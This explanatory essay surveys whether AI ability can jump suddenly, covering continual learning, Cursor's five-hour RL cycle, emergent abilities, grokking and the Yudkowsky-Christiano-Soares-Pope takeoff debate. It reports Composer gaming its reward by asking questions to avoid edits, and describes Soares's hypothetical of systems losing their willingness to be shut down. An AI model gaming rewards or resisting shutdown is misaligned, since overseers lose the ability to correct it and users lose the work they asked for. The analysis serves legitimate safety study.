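# Capability jumps between AI model generations and learning within a deployed system

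## How does a new model generation differ from a model that keeps learning?

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have mostly improved in steps. A developer trains a model, releases it in a fixed state, and later replaces it with a stronger one. A model generation is a newly trained model that replaces its developer's previous strongest model. A new employee, by contrast, gets better at the job by doing it. Researchers call the machine equivalent continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier abilities. How suddenly AI ability can rise depends partly on whether it comes from new generations or from continual learning, and on whether the two stay separate.

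### How developers train, release and replace a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Everything the model can do without outside help is stored in the weights.

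A training run is the period of computation in which a developer sets or changes a model's weights before release. It begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and code, and each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment of the weights. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts helped write. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

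In post-training, the developer first trains the base model on selected examples of good work, then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a human rater or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Automatic checks work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats pretraining as still more important and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

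Deployment is the use of a model for real work, whether inside the developer's company or by the public. The weights are normally frozen at this point, so the model uses the same ones for every request. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) observed in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that, as of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. If every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily corrupt the model, and even well-meaning ones might gradually erase its original training. But freezing leaves all the adapting to engineers, as the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complained in a March 2026 paper. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* summarises their description of this work, in which human experts collect data, design the training and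 rebuild models that fail in new conditions.

### What becomes of a corrected mistake

Suppose a programmer at a British firm asks a model for code that sorts invoices by date. The code treats the invoice date 03/04/2026 as 4 March, but the firm means 3 April. She points out the error and the model corrects the code.

If the model is frozen and nothing else stores the exchange, the correction lasts only as long as the session. It stays in the context window, the text that the model can process at once, and affects every later answer. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to its current input without any change to its weights. Even Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. But when the programmer opens a new session, the same model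 may well produce 4 March again, and her colleague's sessions never included the correction.

If she has a personal account, her correction could still become a few lines in the training data of a later model. OpenAI says it may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, but that it does not train on content from its Team and Enterprise plans.

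A second possibility is that the system keeps written notes. ChatGPT has had such a feature since April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the early version as dependent on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. A background process introduced in April 2025 writes memories from past conversations without a request, and the 2026 version also revises them as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. The system supplies these memories as context for later chats. Before the programmer typed anything, the model's input would already include a note that her firm puts the day first in dates, so the code would probably be right the first time.

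Saving notes leaves the model's weights unchanged. Transformer compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes can also become outdated. If the firm starts putting the year first in dates, the old note will cause errors until something replaces it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the feature does not retain every detail. Perhaps the more serious limit is that skill at debugging can't be written down in a sentence the way a date format can.

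The firm could instead have the weights changed in its own copy of the model. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights on top of the frozen base model. One correction would hardly justify this, so the firm would gather examples of correctly handled invoices and pay for a short training job. The adapted copy should then read the firm's dates properly for every employee, with no note in the input, and nothing would change for anyone outside the firm. According to Transformer, the method is good for small updates but inadequate for larger changes of skill. Heavier changes to the weights risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model stores something new. Separate copies also become different from one another. If models developed with use, Wilf-Townsend points out, there would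 be at least as many models as users, and what one copy gained would not help the others.

Pooling gets around that by merging what many copies have learned into one shared model. The company Cursor does something close to this with Composer, its programming model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the weights. It then tests the result for regressions and releases it if the scores hold up.

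The programmer's complaint would presumably count against the behaviour that provoked it, since Cursor measures dissatisfied follow-up messages, among other things. A single complaint would have little effect, because the signal is noisy and the method needs large batches to make progress. The shared model also shouldn't learn that the day comes first in a date, because that is wrong for most American firms. But it could learn a useful habit from thousands of similar complaints, such as checking the date format before writing the code.

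At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions, normally a good habit, to put off risky edits, because the reward scheme did not penalise it for code it never wrote. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the scheme. The measured benefits so far are modest. In a comparison on live users, the updated Composer 1.5 made edits that survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and had a 10.3% shorter response delay. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues do not state how many five-hour cycles this took.

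### What each route can change

When a developer trains a new generation, it can change almost anything, including the network's design and size, the data, the amount of computation and the training method. A model that learns in deployment keeps the same design but gains experience that may be hard to get any other way. Jackson and colleagues argue that developers can faithfully simulate a programmer's computer but have much more trouble simulating the programmer.

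In November 2026, OpenAI published a rare measurement of the first route, a plot of its base models' log-perplexity on held-out code (code set aside for testing). Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, or L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ over N tokens. Lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce striking results in mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct next token therefore rose from roughly 37% to 40% to 47%.

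The plot also shows that "generation" is a loose term for what happens inside a laboratory. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored nearly the same. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar shift across the industry since January 2025. The plot calls for some caution because the held-out data set is small, a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the scores, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

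A successor need not involve a new pretraining run. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base as Composer 2, Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5, and reports a substantial improvement from further post-training alone. Version numbers don't reliably show whether a model has a new base. Developers now put out frequent point releases, which change only the digit after the point, and on OpenAI's plot the base models start to improve again at a point release, GPT-5.3. By late November 2026, the company had reached GPT-6.2, in versions named Astra and Sol, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

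Composer's five-hour cycle is harder to classify. Its lessons come from use, as in continual learning, but each version stays frozen until the next one replaces it, and Cursor's engineers choose the rewards and tests. It seems equally fair to call this continual learning or a very fast version of the ordinary cycle of training and replacement. The speed of progress depends on where the lessons come from, how much of the system they can change, and how long they take to reach users.

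### What "sudden" can mean

Arguments about sudden progress are often confused because "sudden" can mean several things, one of which is that a step is large. From here on, a "jump" means a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted, stated where possible as months or years of progress at the old rate. A large improvement over the previous model is not a jump if it was on trend.

A model that keeps learning also differs from a new model generation in how often it changes. Composer makes small changes several times a day, while a laboratory that pretrains a new base model may wait months for a single large improvement. With frequent enough updates, a system that improves gradually could overtake one that improves in rare, large steps, without ever showing a jump in capability.

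Laboratories can also have more capable models than the ones they release. OpenAI's plot includes an internal model that is ahead of the released GPT-6.2, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally. A laboratory that makes three modest improvements in private and releases only the last model will appear to outsiders to have made one large jump.

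The reverse can also happen, when insiders see an abrupt change before anyone else does. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks a similar transformation is plausible in AI research. thezvi accepts this account but doubts it shows that lower log-perplexity caused the leap, because so much else was improving at the same time.

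That disagreement leads to the first of three questions: can ability rise abruptly, by either route, when the things that produce it grow smoothly?

The second difference is speed. Users don't benefit from a better training method until the developer has trained a model with it, a wait known as the retraining delay. A model that learned in deployment could pass on what it learned within hours, but only within the limits of its existing design. It is unclear which approach would be faster over a year or a decade.

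The third question is what happens if the routes merge, so that a system in use also directs its own training or builds its successor. This could shorten the takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level. The early signs are small. OpenAI reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, though the company credits its steep progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computation. A November 2026 preprint, covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly. In its best session, the model reportedly raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

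## Can ability jump when its causes change smoothly?

The inputs to AI ability, such as computation, data and better training methods, mostly grow steadily. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think the results could still be abrupt. They answer "Probably" in an entry in the book's online supplement titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They accept that AI progress looks smooth on some measures. For example, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as tracked by the research organisation METR, has roughly followed an exponential curve for several years. But a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, as in their example of nuclear fission.

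### Chain reactions

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Adding uranium raises k smoothly, and the individual neutrons behave no differently once k passes 1. Suppose that k is 0.99. One fission leads on average to 0.99 fissions in the next round and 0.98 in the round after that, and by the time the chain dies out it has produced about 100 in all:

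1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) = 1/0.01 = 100

At k = 1.01, each round of the reaction is 1% larger than the one before. After 1,000 rounds, the reaction is about 21,000 times its original size (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect, a large change in outcome caused by a small change in an underlying quantity.

For AI progress to behave like this, its output has to feed back into its input, as when an AI builds a smarter AI, which then builds a smarter one still. Each improvement must keep leading to more than one further improvement of similar size, which means k must stay above 1. This is hard to sustain because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't run more experiments just because it has more ideas. If k fell back below 1 after a few rounds, progress would speed up for a while and then return to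 something like its old speed.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. At k = 1.01, a reaction takes about 70 rounds to double. In fission, 70 rounds can pass in far less than a second, but if a round of AI research took a month, they would take almost six years. A feedback loop only slightly above the threshold could therefore grow slowly, and a sudden takeoff would need either short rounds or a k well above 1.

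The same formula implies that there would be some warning, because AI research should speed up a great deal before it can sustain itself. Each improvement made by people leads to two improvements in total when k is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. Whether anyone could use the warning depends on how fast k is rising. If it rose by 0.01 a month, only ten months would separate a tenfold boost from a self-sustaining reaction.

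Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a jump could also come from something other than feedback. Current systems might lack some component, such as long-term memory or continual learning, and something might "click" once a laboratory supplies it. They treat the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has had at least one threshold, but they concede that nobody knows where the thresholds are for AI. Reaching the next one might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research. Given this uncertainty, the fission analogy shows that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth results, but not that a jump is probable. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would be unwise to wait for obvious signs before acting, and add that their wider case against building superintelligence does not depend on a fast takeoff.

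### Tasks with many steps

An ability can also appear suddenly without any feedback if the task has many steps. Suppose a firm wants an AI system to move its records to new accounting software. The job has 50 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the system gets each step right with probability p, it completes the job with probability p⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
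|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If the system gets each step right 95% of the time, it looks competent on any single step but is useless for the whole job. At 99.9%, the firm can probably hand the job over. A manager who tried the system once a year might see it go from hopeless to dependable between one attempt and the next, even though its error rate had fallen steadily.

Whether this counts as a jump depends on which trend one extrapolates. It would surprise someone who plotted the success rate on this particular job, but not someone who plotted errors per step. One could also plot the length of job that the system completes half the time, which is about 14 steps when 95% of steps succeed, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. That length grows smoothly as errors fall, so a curve like METR's could rise without a sudden change while one job after another went from impossible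 to routine.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one, but real systems often do recover. If this one caught and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step would rise from 95% to 99.5%, and its success rate would go from 8% to 78%. A single new skill, such as checking its own work, can therefore greatly improve a system's performance on long tasks. Mathematical proofs are also long chains of steps, which may be part of why OpenAI's models began to solve open problems so abruptly after a fairly modest gain in predicting the next token.

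### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of this debate took place in 2022 and 2023 and concerned what were called emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper plotted published test scores from several families of models against training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. On a test that included three-digit addition, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at about 10²³ FLOPs.

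Results on a test called Word in Context show how badly such a pattern can mislead a forecaster. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, beat chance when trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might partly explain the jumps, since many of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. On six of the tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which OpenAI plots as log-perplexity, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick the right option.

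Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributed the jumps almost entirely to scoring. They assumed that a model with N weights gives the correct token a probability of p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a constant and α is negative, so that p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, accuracy is about p^L, as in the accounting-software example. Scores on multiple-choice questions can also jump, because a model scores nothing when it gives the right one of two options a probability of 49% and full marks at 51%.

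Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability could come from the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact scoring, the ability appeared suddenly. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the small models performed above chance. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will get a five-digit answer right only about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a short test. On BIG-Bench, the large collection of tests behind many of the claims of emergence, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers could even make abilities appear suddenly in image-processing networks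 by choosing a strict enough measure.

This was strong evidence that many sudden gains are predictable from something that changes more smoothly, but weaker evidence that the gains don't matter, since a person who needs a sum usually needs every digit to be right. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

Later reviews have not settled the question, partly because the dispute is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly on a finer measure, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) finds the original definition flawed because it depends on which models exist. If developers had built only large models, every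 model would have the ability and nobody would call it emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reviews another explanation, that larger models simply get better at learning from examples in a prompt and, after post-training, at following instructions. If so, a jump on one test could reflect a gradual gain in a much more general skill.

### Sudden learning within a training run

All of those comparisons were between finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also track a single model as it trains, which has given better evidence of real jumps in ability.

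The best-known early case is grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports it in a tiny network with about 400,000 weights. The network was trained on half of a table of division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96 the way hours do on a clock. Each number appeared as an abstract symbol, so the network had to work out the missing entries from the ones it had seen. It answered the training problems almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. It got almost none of the unseen problems right until about 100,000 steps, then climbed to near-perfect accuracy by about a million. It had apparently memorised the answers first and found the rule much later.

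The climb after the long plateau may have taken up most of the run, so calling it "sudden" could be misleading. The effect was also strongest when the network had barely enough examples. With more of them, performance on unseen problems followed performance on the training problems much more closely. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to a difference in how the overall size of the weights affects errors on training problems and on unseen ones. They removed it from arithmetic tasks and produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules. So grokking is probably better understood as a result of particular training conditions than as a general law of learning.

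More recent experiments on language models suggest a different mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models and compares them to the abrupt gains of GPT-3. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models, which have copies saved at many points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten versions of each size with different random starting weights.

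One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability that a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Harsh scoring can't explain this, because the probability of a single token is the kind of smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended. The jump also came at a different time in each version. Larger models jumped earlier on average, all ten versions of the two largest jumped eventually, and some of the smaller ones never did.

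Baherwani and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the model. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of the text affect the next prediction. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the item to copy, and the model needed both. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed.

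A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues found that, on many tasks, models of the same size tend either to succeed reliably or to fail completely. Larger models are more likely to succeed. The average over many training runs would therefore look smooth even if no single run did, but a laboratory that trains one flagship model at a time sees only individual runs.

These were narrow tasks in models hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. A large model probably learns an enormous number of such skills at different moments, so its general ability would rise fairly smoothly. For general ability to jump, the model would have to learn many of these skills at once, or many would have to depend on the same missing skill. The Pythia experiments don't show whether this happens in the largest models.

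### Jumps in older technologies

Another approach is to ask how often technologies have jumped in the past, as the research group AI Impacts did in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

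AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to more than a century. Many of these were in patchy data, where the earlier trend was hard to determine. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly broke with a well-established trend. Grace (2020), AI Impacts' summary of the findings, describes the circumstances of each.

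| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of taller pyramids |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | An engineer's ambition, with too little demand |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable in place of ships |
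| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 | A weapon meant to frighten a city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A very busy crossing and a new theory of design |
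| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 | Only a very fast missile can fly that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

The transatlantic flight is perhaps the most useful case for thinking about AI. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. All the earlier gains in speed then showed up in the record at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

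About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, clear jump. That share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The measured size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential curve but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits warships of the period better. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a jump coincided with one of the changes. A jump in AI ability may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow.

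Two of the trends were in AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was not ten years ahead of earlier progress in image recognition, though only two years of earlier results existed for comparison. Ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast, and a jump of two or three years could matter a great deal without meeting it. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it has found no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but it considers the question open.

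### Does a worse version usually come first?

*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a general reason to expect continuity. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make, so if many people are trying to make something and the worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will probably make the worse version first. An AI that could transform the economy should therefore follow a slightly weaker one that has already transformed a good deal of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted from this that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

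The historical record gives some support to Christiano's view that progress is smoothest where people are competing to improve the very thing being measured. Of the 88 jumps that AI Impacts found, 73 were in what it calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but not the main purpose of the work. Measures closer to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, had only two jumps, neither of them large, but AI Impacts had only six trends of this kind.

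Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that an earlier version of a technology can be nearly the same as a later one but have almost none of its effect. In his view, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the ability. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining in Chicago, the pile of uranium and graphite was very nearly a reactor but had little practical use. DeepMind's first AlphaFold also predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing laboratory methods.

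This reply works only if the last component a job needs arrives quickly or is nearly useless below some minimum, as an aeroplane's range was. Suppose a job needs all six of its components to work, and five are 90% reliable while the sixth works only 5% of the time. The job succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising the sixth component to 90% brings the success rate to 53%, an 18-fold gain from one improvement. But if the sixth component improves gradually, so does the success rate, and plenty of worse versions come first.

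Christiano's side replies that new approaches usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that in an important field, people invest in them well before they pull ahead. Observers can then watch two smooth curves and estimate when they will cross. Grace similarly argues that anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that the record for reaching another continent would leap once missiles could fly far enough. A missing component can therefore cause a large but unsurprising jump, provided that someone knows which component is missing and tracks it separately.

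The long-term memory and continual learning that the supplement suggests for AI already exist in weak forms, such as ChatGPT's written notes and Composer's five-hour training cycle, roughly as one would expect from Christiano's argument. A jump is still possible, because a memory that loses one important detail in 20 may be little help on a job that depends on 50 of them.

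## What does human evolution suggest about sudden gains?

Human evolution is the oldest example in the debate about sudden gains, and it involves both ways AI could improve. Genes change between generations, somewhat as a developer replaces one model with another, while a brain keeps learning throughout life, as a deployed system might. Most people in the debate accept that humans became far more capable than other apes very quickly by evolutionary standards. They disagree about which process was responsible and whether AI development has anything like it.

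### Three or four times the brain

The simplest version of the argument compares humans with chimpanzees. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, the two brains have much the same structure, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It reached that size gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a modest increase in brain size took humans past a threshold, and that something similar can probably happen with AI.

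AI models have already grown by much more than a factor of four. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion, a 1,200-fold increase in four years. That is equivalent to five or six successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The models became far more useful, but no single step gave AI anything like the advantage that humans have over chimpanzees. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because a weight isn't equivalent to a piece of brain and the threshold might be at a larger size.

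Timing is a more serious difficulty. Humans had roughly their present anatomy and intelligence 100,000 years ago but spent most of the time since without farming or writing. A large brain may have been necessary for a moon landing, but something else had to build up first. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, suggesting that the decisive change may have been the ability to communicate, the ability to grasp abstract ideas worth communicating, or a mixture of abilities that each had to become good enough. They also concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start.

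Christiano, who expects most things to be preceded by a worse version, explains the gap differently. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. It would therefore be unsurprising if some simple change could make chimpanzees much better at science, since there was little selection pressure for it. AI developers work directly on the abilities that customers pay for, so they should find such simple improvements early. They could still neglect some abilities. If laboratories compete mainly on tests that a frozen model can take in one sitting, the ability to learn a job over several months might improve suddenly once somebody works on it.

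### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, used the comparison with evolution to forecast what he called a "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thinks it probably won't need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for building rockets.

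He also expects the AI's alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its developers want, to fail at the same moment. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. It produced animals with hunger and lust, which served fitness well enough in the surroundings where they evolved. When humans became clever enough to understand fitness, they didn't start to pursue it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

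Soares argues that ability would spread further than alignment because many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking. An AI that gets better at enough of these tasks will tend to become generally competent. Nothing similar pushes it towards particular goals, because accurate thinking is useful whatever the goal is. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the systems keep what they learned about clear thinking but lose their willingness to be shut down, since a system with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run.

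The claim about speed and the claim about alignment are independent. Ability could jump in a system whose goals stayed as its developers intended, and alignment could fail gradually while ability grew slowly. The condom example bears only on alignment, since it would work just as well if humans had taken another million years to invent condoms. On speed, Soares points to measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, on which humans with machines abruptly overtook every other animal. But these leaps came long after the human brain had reached its present form, which suggests that they depended heavily on accumulated knowledge.

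The forecast does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. Soares considers this one possible route to a sudden gain in capability, but humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He also lists the replies he usually hears, including that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser and that human power came from the invention of culture, but declines to argue with them further.

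### What evolution threw away

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) develops both of those replies into a detailed objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He starts from the point that what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. In his account, only genes connect one generation to the next, and natural selection changes them very slightly each time. Human culture added another connection by letting people pass on some of what they had learned.

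Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes well over a billion updates in that time:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Natural selection takes one step per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of lifetime learning enters culture, that is about 126,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation is crude because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. It also implies that culture needed to preserve only about one part in a billion of lifetime learning to match the pace of genes, and that any increase beyond that would have looked like a dramatic acceleration.

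On this account, individual ability rose smoothly as brains became larger and more efficient, rather than jumping. An enormous amount of what individuals learned in their lifetimes was lost until culture made it possible to keep some of it. To reproduce the effect in AI, a developer would have to run a learning process for billions of steps, delete the result, make one small adjustment to the design and start again. Developers instead use small models to settle the details, then put most of their computation into one large model. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run.

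One could reply that developers also throw away old models and train new ones from scratch. Pope's answer is that each leading model uses a multiple of the computation that went into the one before, so there is little to recover. Suppose each generation uses ten times as much as the last. All the earlier generations together then used one-ninth as much as the newest:

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

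Perfect reuse would add 11%. If computation only doubled with each generation, all the earlier generations together would have used about as much as the newest, so perfect reuse would double the total. Both gains are tiny compared with a factor of 100,000. Some developers already reuse an old base model, as Cursor did.

The historical account is the weaker part of the objection. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, so some learning passed between generations without human culture. There is also no consensus on which innovation set humans apart. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) credits this point to the researcher Jan Kulveit and lists symbolic language, accurate imitation and new social structures as candidates. Pope says his conclusion depends on understanding the mechanism. If the cause was something other than an increase in how much knowledge each generation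 could pass on, it is harder to show that AI training lacks it. But this uncertainty is also a problem for anyone who uses evolution to predict a jump, since they can't say what an AI would need to acquire.

### The jumps that Pope allows

Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible by two routes. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or an AI could deliberately seek out new training data that gives it useful abilities. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might set up a very fast cycle of gathering and analysing biological data. The first route corresponds fairly closely to building a successor, and the second to learning after release.

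He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. The gains should also be narrower. Humans became good at so many things because science kept adding to what they could learn from. An AI moving into a new field would probably also need new data from that field, which can mean waiting for experiments.

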